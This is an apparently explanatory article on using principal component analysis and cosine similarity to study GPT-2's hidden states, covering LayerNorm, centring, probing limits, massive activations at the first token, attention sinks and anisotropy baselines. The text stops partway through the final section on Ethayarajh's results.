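# Principal component analysis and cosine similarity on the hidden states of GPT-2-scale language models

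## What hidden states are and what the two measurements compute

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors differ most, and cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors. Researchers apply both to language models because a language model turns each piece of its input text into a vector, changes that vector in stages, and computes its prediction from the result. The intermediate vectors are the model's hidden states, or activation vectors. Much of this work uses GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, especially its smallest version.

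Researchers were running PCA on hidden states before the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2, existed. In 1991, Elman used it to follow the path of a simple recurrent network's hidden states as the network processed a sentence word by word (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

### From text to next-token scores

GPT-2 takes a stretch of text and scores every possible next token. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained four sizes of the model for *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). They used 40 GB of text from slightly over 8 million documents, which they collected by following links from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma.

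| Version | Parameters as first published | Blocks | Dimensions of a hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 12 | 768 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 24 | 1,024 |
| GPT-2 large | 762 million | 36 | 1,280 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,542 million | 48 | 1,600 |

The weight matrices of the small GPT-2 model add up to 124.4 million parameters. mathemakitten's proposed edit to the model's download page, *Add note that this is the smallest version of the model*, also gives 124 million. The literature sometimes gives 117 million for the same weights, which is too low. "GPT-2-scale model" below means any transformer language model with roughly 100 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

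A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list of 50,257. Radford and colleagues built the list with byte pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges sequences that occur often. They blocked most merges between letters and punctuation, because otherwise the list filled up with variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". They allowed merges with spaces, so the token for a word usually includes the space in front of it. The *GPT-2* page of Hugging Face's software documentation gives an example in which "Hello world" becomes tokens 15496 and 995, while the same text with a space in front becomes 18435 and 995. The two forms of "Hello" have separate vectors, so anyone who averages hidden states by word has to decide whether to pool the two forms.

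Each token then selects a row from a table of token embeddings, $E$, with 50,257 rows and 768 columns. Its position in the text selects a row from a second table, $P$, with 1,024 rows, one for each position that the model can handle. The sum is the starting vector for position $t$:

$$h_0(t) = E_{\text{token}(t)} + P_t$$

Twelve blocks follow. Each contains an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention layer has 12 heads, each of which computes a weighted average of information from position $t$ and the positions before it; a mask blocks everything later in the text. The MLP works on each position alone, expanding its input to 3,072 values, applying a nonlinear function and reducing the result to 768 values again. In Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2*, the order of operations in one block is

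$$a = h + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}_1(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = a + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}_2(a))$$

where LN stands for LayerNorm, of which more below. Both lines add something to the existing vector, and neither replaces it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and define it as the original embedding plus the outputs of all previous layers. In GPT-2 small the final vector at a position is therefore the starting vector plus 24 additions. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads do this.

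They also point out that, ignoring LayerNorm, the residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating the whole 768-dimensional space, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. On this view, a single coordinate, say number 138, need not mean anything, and a measurement should preferably not depend on the choice of axes. Cosine similarity and PCA both meet this condition, because a rotation preserves every angle and the principal components rotate with the data.

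LayerNorm sits at the entrance to every attention layer and every MLP, and once more after the last block. It takes a single hidden state, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of its 768 coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned gain $g_i$ and offset $b_i$ to each coordinate:

$$\text{LN}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + b_i$$

The constant $\varepsilon$, 0.00001 in GPT-2, prevents division by zero. Before the gain and offset, the output has a length of about $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$ for almost any input. A block therefore receives the direction of the hidden state but almost no information about its length, which is a good reason to compare states by angle. Length still matters in one way, because adding a vector of a given size turns a long hidden state less than a short one.

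After block 12 and the final LayerNorm comes the unembedding matrix, which turns the last state into one score (a logit) per vocabulary entry. GPT-2 uses the token embedding table $E$ a second time for this:

$$\text{score}_j(t) = E_j \cdot \text{LN}_f(h_{12}(t))$$

A softmax function converts the 50,257 scores into probabilities for the token at position $t+1$. Each score is the dot product of the final state and a token's embedding, so it depends on the embedding's length as well as the alignment of the two vectors. A ranking of tokens by cosine similarity to the final state can therefore differ from the model's own ranking.

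### From a run over text to a matrix

Running GPT-2 small on a text of $n$ tokens and saving the hidden states at one layer gives a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and 768 columns, where row $t$ is the state at position $t$. More texts add more rows. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, ran GPT-2 on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens each from old books, which gives 131,072 rows per layer. They name GPT-2 large as their model but number its blocks from 0 to 11, which matches the 12 blocks of GPT-2 small, not the 36 of GPT-2 large, so anyone repeating the work should check the code first.

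Those 131,072 rows are not independent, because neighbouring positions in a passage share nearly all of their preceding text and the position embeddings are the same in every passage. Statistics that assume independent samples will therefore underestimate uncertainty.

In version 3.2.0 of the Hugging Face library, requesting all hidden states of GPT-2 small returns 13 arrays: the starting vectors, the outputs of blocks 1 to 11, and the output of block 12 after the final LayerNorm. The raw output of block 12 is not included, so any jump between the last two arrays combines the effects of block 12 and the final LayerNorm.

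### Cosine similarity

For two vectors $x$ and $y$, cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Multiplying either vector by a positive number does not change it. For vectors scaled to length 1, the squared distance is $\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(x,y)$, so a plot that preserves the distances between unit-length hidden states also shows their cosine similarities.

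Adding the same vector to every hidden state changes their cosine similarities, because cosine similarity depends on angles measured from the origin. If all the hidden states share a large component, every pair has a high cosine similarity, however much the states differ otherwise. GPT-2's hidden states are spread unevenly over directions, which researchers call anisotropy, so a raw cosine of 0.9 means little without knowing the typical cosine between the hidden states of two randomly chosen tokens.

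### Principal component analysis

PCA looks for the directions along which the rows of $X$ vary most. It takes four steps.

1. Centre the matrix. Compute the average row $m$ and subtract it from every row, giving $X_c$.
2. Form the covariance matrix, $C = \frac{1}{n-1}X_c^{\top}X_c$. For GPT-2 small it has 768 rows and 768 columns, however long the text.
3. Find the eigenvectors of $C$, the unit vectors $v_i$ for which $Cv_i = \lambda_i v_i$, and sort them from the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ to the smallest. These are the principal components. They are at right angles to one another, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the data along $v_i$.
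4. Project. The score of a row on component $i$ is its dot product with $v_i$ after centring. Two scores per row give the familiar scatter plot.

Most software computes the singular value decomposition $X_c = USV^{\top}$ instead of forming the covariance matrix. The columns of $V$ are the same components, and each eigenvalue follows from a singular value by $\lambda_i = s_i^2/(n-1)$. The sign of each component is arbitrary with either method, so a plot may come out mirrored on another machine even though the result is equivalent.

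Any such plot should show each component's share of the variance, $\lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$. If the states varied equally in all 768 directions, each component would hold 0.13% of the variance and a two-dimensional plot would show 0.26%. The full list of shares is useful even without a plot. Elhage and colleagues ran PCA on the token embeddings and unembeddings of their models and found that the variance per component fell off quickly in the wider ones. They concluded that the token vectors use a fairly small part of the space and leave the rest free for other layers.

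Centring in step 1 subtracts a vector, the mean over all the rows. LayerNorm subtracts a single number from each state, the mean of that state's own coordinates, so it does not replace centring. To preserve the position of the origin in their plots, Ning and colleagues fit their PCA without centring.

### Four vectors by hand

Take four "hidden states" with two coordinates each. All four have a large value in the first coordinate, and their average is (10, 0).

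| Vector | Original | Centred | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (12, 1) | (2, 1) | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| b | (11, 2) | (1, 2) | 2.12 | −0.71 |
| c | (8, −1) | (−2, −1) | −2.12 | −0.71 |
| d | (9, −2) | (−1, −2) | −2.12 | 0.71 |

The dot product of a and c is 12 × 8 + 1 × (−1) = 95, and their lengths are √145 and √65, so their cosine is 95 / 97.08 = 0.98 and they look nearly identical. After centring, the dot product is 2 × (−2) + 1 × (−1) = −5 and both lengths are √5, so the cosine is −1 and the vectors point in exactly opposite directions. Centring lowers the cosine of a and b from 0.995 to 0.8. Across all six pairs, the cosines range from 0.92 to 0.996 before centring and from −1 to 0.8 afterwards.

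The centred cosine of −1 between a and c depends on this average. Adding a few hundred vectors from another source would change both the average and the cosine. Anyone reporting a centred cosine therefore needs to state which data they used to compute the mean.

For the principal components, the squares of the centred first coordinates add up to 10, so do those of the second, and the products of the two coordinates add up to 8. Dividing by $n - 1 = 3$ gives

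$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 10/3 & 8/3 \\ 8/3 & 10/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $C$ by (1, 1) gives (6, 6), so the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 6. The other eigenvector is (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 2/3. The first principal component, the diagonal, accounts for 6 / (6 + 2/3) = 90% of the variance. Points a and b both project to 2.12 on it, and c and d both project to −2.12.

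Without centring, the leading direction changes to roughly (1, 0.02), which is almost exactly the direction of the average vector, and it accounts for 98% of the sum of squares. The scores are close to 12, 11, 8 and 9, the values in the first column of the data. Most of that 98% reflects how far the data lie from the origin, so the higher percentage doesn't mean the fit is better.

### Three meanings of "the model represents X"

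Suppose a plot of hidden states from GPT-2 puts plural nouns on one side and singular nouns on the other. The statement "the model represents grammatical number" could mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence.

By themselves, the two measurements show only that a property such as grammatical number correlates with the geometry of the hidden states. For example, nouns of the same number have higher cosines with each other, or singular and plural nouns separate along a principal component.

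*X can be decoded from the state.* For example, a probe, which is a classifier trained on hidden states with known labels, predicts whether nouns that were not in its training data are singular or plural.

*The model uses X to produce its output.* For example, changing the part of the hidden state that carries grammatical number changes the verb that GPT-2 predicts next. Researchers test this kind of claim with a causal intervention, in which they alter a hidden state during a run and measure the effect on the output.

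A property can be decodable from hidden states even when a plot of them shows no visible pattern. If a and d in the example above are "plural" and b and c are "singular", the first component does not separate the classes, despite carrying 90% of the variance, because each of its two points holds one plural and one singular. The second component, with the remaining 10%, separates them perfectly. A 768-dimensional space has many more directions that a two-dimensional plot leaves out, so the absence of clusters in such a plot is poor evidence that information is missing.

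Even a successful probe may have detected something other than the intended property. According to *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe for grammatical category may mainly identify the word and get the category right because particular words tend to belong to particular categories. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes meant to detect whether a statement is true. They did badly on negated statements, even after training that included other negated examples, so they had probably learned a feature that was only correlated with truth in the training sets. The same work notes that if every probe one tries fails, that is strong but not conclusive evidence that the information is absent.

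*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a partial remedy called the control task. The researcher gives every word type a random label and trains the same kind of probe on those labels. Random labels contain no grammar, so a probe that does well on them is memorising words. Only the amount by which the probe does better on the real labels than on the random ones is evidence for the concept.

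A probe can accurately decode information from a hidden state even if the model doesn't use that information. In GPT-2, every attention layer, every MLP and the unembedding take their input through LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Adding the same number to all 768 coordinates of a hidden state therefore has no effect on the output. If some property of the text appeared only in that shared offset, a probe on the raw residual stream could decode it perfectly, even though it would not affect any prediction.

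*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the example of verb agreement, in which the verb should agree in number with the subject and not with a noun in a prepositional phrase. In "the keys to the cabinet", the numbers of both nouns might well be decodable from the hidden state at the last word. A probe can't show which of them affects the model's choice between "are" and "is". That requires changing the state. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) divides probing methods into correlational ones, which test whether a property is present, and causal ones, which test how the model uses it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls the correlational nature of ordinary probing the main concern about the method. Cosine similarity and PCA are also correlational. They are safer than a probe in that they have no labels to overfit, but weaker in that nobody has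 tested them on held-out labels.

### Why small open models

OpenAI released the smallest GPT-2 first and temporarily withheld the larger ones. In the release notes, it described the small model as less proficient than the largest version but useful for a wide range of research "which could also apply to larger models". Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs for a related reason. Because modern models are so complex, they found it most fruitful to start with the simplest ones and work up.

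Practical reasons probably mattered at least as much. PCA on hidden states requires access to those states, which a text-only interface does not provide. GPT-2's weights are free to download, and the small model takes about half a gigabyte in 32-bit precision. The 131,072 states of one layer, at 768 numbers each, take another 0.4 gigabytes, so the whole analysis fits on a laptop. The released weights have also stayed the same since 2019, so anyone can check earlier measurements on the same model and correct them directly.

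The findings may carry over to other models to different degrees. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to every token at the start, so position enters the residual stream directly. LLaMA, a later model from Meta, instead rotates vectors inside the attention heads according to position. Ning and colleagues compared the two and found that the wavy curve GPT-2's states trace along the sequence was much less clear in LLaMA.

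## Choosing which activations to record

The results of PCA and cosine similarity depend on which vectors a researcher records. The researcher has to choose the text, token positions, layers and point within the block, and decide whether to record before or after LayerNorm and whether to average over a word's occurrences. The choice of positions causes the most trouble because, in GPT-2's middle layers, the first token's hidden state is many times longer than those of the other tokens and can determine a principal component by itself.

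### Where in the block to read

"Block output" can mean either the residual stream after the block, which includes everything that earlier layers added, or only the vector that the block added. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) record the residual stream in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, and most of the measurements below also use it.

The residual stream and the vector a block adds to it can give very different results at the same layer. In GPT-2 XL, the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% with each block over most of the network. If a block produces this growth by adding a vector at right angles to the existing state, the cosine similarity between the states before and after is 1/1.045, or about 0.96. Neighbouring layers therefore look alike in the residual stream even when the block has added a vector in an entirely new direction.

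A block's contribution is the state after it minus the state before it, which equals the sum of what the attention layer and the MLP added. Recording those two separately requires a hook, a function that the software runs whenever a chosen part of the network finishes its computation.

### Before or after LayerNorm

Every attention layer and every MLP has its own LayerNorm with its own gains, and there is another LayerNorm after the last block, so "after LayerNorm" could refer to 25 different places in GPT-2 small. *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), a survey of GPT-2 weights and activations by the AI company Conjecture, plots the LayerNorm gains in block 5 of GPT-2 medium. They cluster around 0.45, with a tail of outliers towards 0. A gain near 0 nearly removes a coordinate from the block's input, so two states that differ mainly in such coordinates look different in the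 residual stream but nearly identical after LayerNorm.

The vector after a component's LayerNorm is the right one for claims about what a particular head or MLP receives. The raw residual stream is better for following a token from layer to layer, because it is the same running sum throughout.

Anyone using the Hugging Face library gets a mixture by default, since in the older source code only the last of the 13 returned arrays comes after the final LayerNorm. Hugging Face's current GPT-2 page describes the arrays as the starting vectors plus the output of each layer and doesn't mention the LayerNorm. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* warns that some models normalise the last hidden state, so the last array may differ from the separate output called `last_hidden_state`. Comparing the two doesn't reveal the mixture in GPT-2, since both come after the final LayerNorm in the older code.

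A better check is to capture the output of block 12 with a hook, apply the final LayerNorm to it, and see whether the result matches the last returned array. If it does, the last array has been normalized and isn't directly comparable with the others. A cosine between the last two arrays would compare a raw vector with one whose coordinates the LayerNorm has rescaled unequally, and subtracting them would not give block 12's contribution.

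A researcher can treat the layers consistently either by using the hooked raw output for block 12 or by applying the final LayerNorm to the states of all layers. The second option suits questions about what the output layer would receive if the network stopped early.

### Which layers

Hidden-state vectors get longer with depth. In GPT-2 small, the average standard deviation of their coordinates rises from about 2 after the first block to nearly 16 after the last. If the coordinates average zero, these values correspond to lengths of roughly 55 and 440. In GPT-2 XL, 2023 measurements over dozens of prompts, excluding the first position, showed that length grew steadily by 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total.

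At least part of this growth comes from the weights. Conjecture found that the matrices that write to the residual stream get larger through the network, while the matrices that read from it stay roughly constant or drop early on. The increase was much weaker in GPT-2 large and XL than in small and medium. A separate test on GPT-2 XL used random vectors, all normalised in the same way, as inputs to each layer's MLP. Between layers 30 and 43, the outputs grew at the same rate as the MLP outputs for real hidden states, although the random inputs did not depend on the layer. But the random inputs produced much longer outputs than real hidden states, so the test does not fully reproduce what happens in the model.

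One proposed reason for this growth is that blocks receive only normalised states. To erase an old feature, a block would have to write that feature's exact negative at the right scale, but LayerNorm removes the scale from the block's input. Writing new features slightly larger than the old ones is easier and has a similar effect. However, the norm of the residual stream decreases in later layers of some of EleutherAI's open language models, so not all transformers show this growth.

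Pooling layers in one PCA weights them unequally because their hidden states differ in length. A state eight times as long as another contributes 64 times as much to the sum of squares, so a pooled analysis of GPT-2 small mostly describes its last few layers. Layer numbers may also not match between results. Item 3 in the library's list of hidden states is the output of the third block, which much code calls block 2 because it counts from 0.

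### Single tokens or type centroids

The simplest matrix has one row per token in the text. It keeps the effects of context, but common tokens fill many of its rows, so the leading components may mainly reflect commas and "the".

The alternative is to use one row per vocabulary item, containing the average of its hidden states over all its occurrences (its type centroid). This gives rare and common words equal weight. It also discards the differences between occurrences, so the two senses of "bank" are averaged into one vector that may resemble neither.

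Centroids have a bias of their own. Suppose the occurrences of a word scatter independently around a true average $\mu$ with total variance $s^2$. The expected squared length of a centroid computed from $n$ occurrences is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c\rVert^2 = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

Averaging a word's hidden states over 100 occurrences gives a centroid with a hundredth of the variance of a single occurrence. Centroids of rare words will therefore lie further from the origin than those of common words, even if their true averages are equally long, and this could appear in a plot as a "frequency direction". Requiring a minimum number of occurrences, or using the same number for every word, reduces the effect.

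### Which text

The text given to the model determines the average that centring subtracts and the variance that PCA finds, so two papers can report different results because they used different corpora. Sun and colleagues used 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens from RedPajama, a large open collection of training text. Conjecture computed covariances from about 10,000 sequences of the Pile, another such collection, while many informal experiments use one sentence.

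The activations also depend on whether the text starts with GPT-2's end-of-text marker, which can double as a beginning marker. Hugging Face's tokeniser does not add it by default, but some other tools do. The abnormal first state belongs to the marker if there is one, and otherwise to the first word of the text. Two researchers running the same sentence can therefore get completely different vectors for its first word.

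### Massive activations at position 0

In GPT-2 small, coordinate 447 of the first token's hidden state reaches about 3,000. Values at later positions are typically around a hundred times smaller. Most of the increase happens in the MLP of the third block, and the residual connections then carry the value forward.

Sun and colleagues gave the first systematic account of such values, which they call massive activations. They loosely define an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median at that layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622, the median was 0.2, and at most four of about 40,000 values qualified. Massive activations occurred in the same few coordinates regardless of the input. They appeared in an early layer, stayed nearly constant through the middle of the network and shrank in the last few layers.

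The tokens that carry massive activations vary by model. Sun and colleagues report them only at the first token in GPT-2. In LLaMA2-7B they also appear at the first full stop or line break, and in some larger models they appear at words such as "and" and "of" too. Dropping the first position is therefore enough to exclude them in GPT-2, but not in many later models.

In GPT-2 XL, the norm of the first token's hidden state starts to fall after layer 35 of 48. In GPT-2 small, the returned arrays don't show how much of that norm remains after block 12, because the final LayerNorm would shrink it whatever block 12 did. This measurement also needs the hook on block 12.

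Sun and colleagues also changed the massive activations during a run, at the layer where they first appear. In LLaMA2-13B, setting them to zero raised WikiText perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting them to their average values left it at 4.88, and zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. The model's predictions depend on the massive activations, but these carry almost no information about the particular text, so Sun and colleagues describe them as fixed biases. They ran this test on LLaMA2 models, so it doesn't show whether GPT-2 would break down as badly.

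In LLaMA2, the coordinates with massive activations were different from the "outlier features", which are coordinates that are fairly large at many tokens. This distinction seems less clear in GPT-2. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows that GPT-2 medium has outliers in particular coordinates at all positions, with the most extreme ones at the first token. Conjecture likewise found two coordinates in GPT-2 small that stand out across tokens and blocks. Such rogue dimensions also distort cosine similarities between ordinary tokens, so dropping position 0 does not remove the distortion.

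### The link to attention sinks

An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to that point. A softmax turns the dot products of the query with the keys into weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values. In GPT-2 medium, Kaul and colleagues found that the first token received 52% of all attention on ordinary web text and was the most attended token for 76% of query-head combinations. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

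The usual explanation is that a head often has nothing useful to contribute, yet its attention weights must still add up to 1. The first token is the only one visible from every position, which makes it a convenient place to put the unused weight. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found evidence for this in LLaMA3-8B. The first token's hidden state has a very large norm there, but its keys and values have unusually small norms. The token gets high attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries, and the head adds little to the residual stream because the token's value is small. GPT-2 small also has keys and values with small norms at the first position in its middle layers.

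A huge hidden state can lead to a short key because LayerNorm rescales it before the key is computed. If coordinate 447 is 3,000 and the rest are negligible, the standard deviation over the 768 coordinates is about 108. Before applying its gain, LayerNorm turns the 3,000 into roughly 27.7 and reduces an ordinary coordinate of 5 to about 0.01. The attention layer therefore receives almost the same vector for every first token, whatever the word.

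An informal experiment on GPT-2 small tested the link by scaling coordinate 447 at the first position after normalisation. Scaling it before normalisation would also have changed the mean and standard deviation, and with them all the other coordinates. On one short prompt, scaling the coordinate up increased attention to the first token for 99.9% of heads and positions from the fifth block to the last, and scaling it down had the opposite effect. This happened because nearly all queries in those blocks have a positive dot product with the part of the key that comes from coordinate 447.

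This evidence is causal, unlike a correlation between long states and high attention. However, it covers only one coordinate, a small change and very little text, and it measures attention rather than the model's predictions. Other parts of the key can also offset the contribution of coordinate 447. In one head of the eighth block, the key's learned bias made the dot product with the complete key negative for most queries.

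### Where they come from

By 2025, researchers had begun to trace both phenomena to the design of transformers and the way people train them. Kaul and colleagues trained their own GPT-2 models of 130 million parameters and changed one ingredient at a time. Removing the position embeddings weakened the sink but did not abolish it. They then replaced the softmax with a version that has an extra 1 in the denominator:

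$$\text{softmax-1}(x_i) = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

If attention weights can add up to less than 1, a head can attend to almost nothing. With such weights, the first token's share of attention fell from 46% to 4%, with no loss in performance. Another run lifted the mask for the first ten tokens, so that every position could attend to all ten. One of the ten still became the attention sink, but it could be any of them.

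Gu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different replacements for softmax. Models of up to 1 billion parameters developed no sinks when they used sigmoid attention, which does not force the weights to add up to a fixed total. With ordinary softmax, sinks appeared during pre-training once the model had trained effectively on enough data, and small learning rates made them less obvious.

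Kaul and colleagues found that the outlier coordinates remained with the new softmax, and traced them to the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights during training. They measured outliers by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. Kurtosis is about 3 for normally distributed values and close to 768 for a 768-dimensional vector with one non-zero coordinate. It was 140 in models trained with the common optimiser Adam, 70 with the related method RMSProp, and about 3 with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

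The difference between Adam and SGD explains why the outliers line up with single coordinates. Ignoring LayerNorm, the residual stream has no privileged basis, so nothing in the architecture favours coordinate 447 over a diagonal direction. SGD respects this rotational symmetry, because it moves the weights along the gradient, and a rotated gradient gives a rotated update. Adam divides the running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square:

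$$\Delta\theta_i \propto -\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\varepsilon}$$

It does this separately for each weight $i$, so the result depends on the choice of axes, and some coordinates can accumulate much larger weights than others.

The model trained with SGD also trained slowest and predicted worst, so it might have lacked outliers because it had learned less. Kaul and colleagues addressed this with OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients with orthogonal matrices before applying Adam's rule. Together with the new softmax, it brought kurtosis down to about 3 without hurting performance. This is convincing evidence that the optimiser causes the alignment with single coordinates, but it is less clear that the optimiser explains the length of the first state. If a rotation spread a single entry of 3,000 evenly over 768 coordinates, each entry would be about 108, but the vector would still have length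 3,000 and cause the same trouble in a PCA.

Sun and colleagues argue that massive activations cause attention to concentrate on their tokens, while Kaul and colleagues treat sinks and outliers as unrelated. But Kaul and colleagues accept that a link is plausible for the extreme values at the first token and mainly deny that it explains outliers elsewhere, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. In the released GPT-2 small, coordinate 447 clearly affects the sink. However, a GPT-2-style model with a separately learned vector for the first position developed a strong sink even though its values at that position stayed between −3 and 3. A massive activation can therefore produce a sink but isn't required for one.

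In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025) traced the long vectors through the layers of LLaMA2-7B. The second layer's MLP raises the average length of first-token states from 3.49 to 932. It does this to inputs with a large component along one particular direction, which first tokens have and most others lack. The next 28 layers hardly change the result, and layer 31 cancels it by adding roughly its negative. The long vectors all point nearly the same way, with an average angle of 3.1 degrees between them, which corresponds to a cosine above 0.998. Wang and colleagues checked their account on a range of models, including GPT-2. Comparing the middle-layer states of the first words of different texts may therefore give near-perfect similarity regardless of what the words are.

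Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the trigger for massive activations to a single coordinate of the input to one MLP. The coordinate's position is fixed for each model, and they appear when its value is large enough, or small enough in some models. In their derivation, the MLP's output then approaches a quadratic expression that mixes a few columns of its output matrix. This result probably does not carry over directly to GPT-2, because GPT-2's MLP applies a nonlinear function to one projection of the input, while LLaMA's multiplies two projections together.

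### What one long vector does to an analysis

Take a text of 1,024 tokens in which the first state has length 3,000 and the other 1,023 have length 100. The squared lengths add up to

$$3000^2 + 1023 \times 100^2 = 9{,}000{,}000 + 10{,}230{,}000 = 19{,}230{,}000$$

The first token accounts for 47% of the total. Without centring, the first principal component would mostly or entirely reflect this token, and the scatter plot would show one distant point and a cluster of all the others. Adding more passages of the same length does not help, because each passage has its own first token.

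Centring can make the problem worse by increasing the first state's share of the total squared length. If the first state is at right angles to the others, and the others have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, subtracting the mean removes about half of the others' squared length but almost none of the first state's. The first state's share then rises to 64%.

The first token's hidden state has a larger effect in short prompts. In a 12-token sentence, a first state of length 3,000 accounts for 99% of the total squared length. The average cosine over all pairs of tokens is much less sensitive to this state, because cosine ignores length. The first token is in 0.2% of the pairs in the long text and 17% in the short sentence.

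First-position activations also distort type centroids. If a word occurs 100 times, once in first position, that one occurrence adds 30 to coordinate 447 of its centroid. Words without a leading space are more likely to open a text, so the centroids of "The" and " the" could differ for this reason alone.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it discards | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
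| Drop position 0 | The 47% share of one vector | The first token's state | Rogue dimensions; growth with depth |
| Scale every state to length 1 | Unequal weight of positions and layers | All information about length | The first token's unusual direction; rogue dimensions |
| Analyse layers separately | Growth with depth | Axes shared between layers | The first token within each layer |

For GPT-2, dropping position 0 loses the least information, because the state there is nearly constant and holds little about the text. If the end-of-text marker comes first, the analysis loses no words, though the marker uses up one of the 1,024 positions and shifts the rest by one. The researcher should remove the row from the matrix after the run, because deleting the first token from the input only makes the next token the first, and zeroing the first token's state during the run may damage the model.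 Rows for padding tokens should also be removed, because their states can develop the same abnormal lengths when the tokens have no earlier text to attend to.

Scaling to unit length reduces the first token's share in the example from 47% to 0.1% and makes PCA consistent with cosine similarity. It is a poor choice if the analysis depends on length, for instance when studying how easily later blocks can change a state's direction. A milder version divides all the states in a layer by that layer's median length, which makes lengths comparable across layers and keeps the differences within each layer. The first token remains as extreme as before, so it still has to be removed.

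Running PCA separately on each layer gives each layer its own mean and components. Component 1 of layer 5 and component 1 of layer 6 may then be different directions, or the same direction with opposite signs, so a plot of one token's scores across layers can show movement that comes only from the change of axes. To follow a token through the network on a single set of axes, it is better to drop position 0, rescale each layer and then fit all the layers together.

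## Measuring how similar two tokens are within a layer

In the last layer of GPT-2 small, the hidden states of two randomly chosen tokens have an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, so a score of 0.92 between two occurrences of "bank" is weak evidence that the model treats them alike. Three of the 768 coordinates account for nearly all of that average, so checking which coordinates produce a score is also useful.

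### The random-pair baseline

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vector changes with its context in GPT-2 small, BERT (a transformer that uses the text on both sides of a word) and ELMo (an older recurrent network). The sentences came from a series of public sentence-similarity tasks, in which the same words recur in different sentences. Ethayarajh kept only words that appeared in at least five different contexts.

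The main measure was self-similarity, the average cosine between the states $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of one word in $n$ contexts:

$$\text{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}\cos(x_j,x_k)$$

A word's self-similarity, the average cosine between its vectors in different contexts, would be 1 in a layer that ignored context. A lower value suggests that context has changed the word's vector, but how much depends on the baseline similarity between words. For this baseline, Ethayarajh used the average cosine between randomly sampled words from different contexts, estimated it separately for each layer from 1,000 sampled words, and subtracted it from the raw score. A self-similarity of 0.95 means context has hardly changed the word if the baseline is 0, but if the baseline is 0.99, two occurrences of the word are less alike on average than two random words.

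The baseline is also the usual measure of anisotropy. Vectors spread evenly over all directions would have an average cosine of 0. In GPT-2 the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in layer 12.

Self-similarity fell with depth in all three models, even after Ethayarajh subtracted the baseline. In GPT-2's last layer it was close to 0, so two occurrences of a word were hardly more alike than two random words. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest values, even though they have few senses. Ethayarajh concluded that upper layers produce more context-specific vectors, and that how context-specific a word's vectors are depends more on the variety of contexts it appears in than on how many senses it has.

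A second measure, intra-sentence similarity, is the average cosine between each word's state and the mean of all the states in its sentence. After subtracting the same baseline, Ethayarajh found values near 0 in most layers of GPT-2 and above 0.20 in nearly all layers of BERT and ELMo. Ethayarajh interprets this to mean that words in the same sentence are no more similar than random words in GPT-2, but two features of the calculation make that interpretation unreliable.

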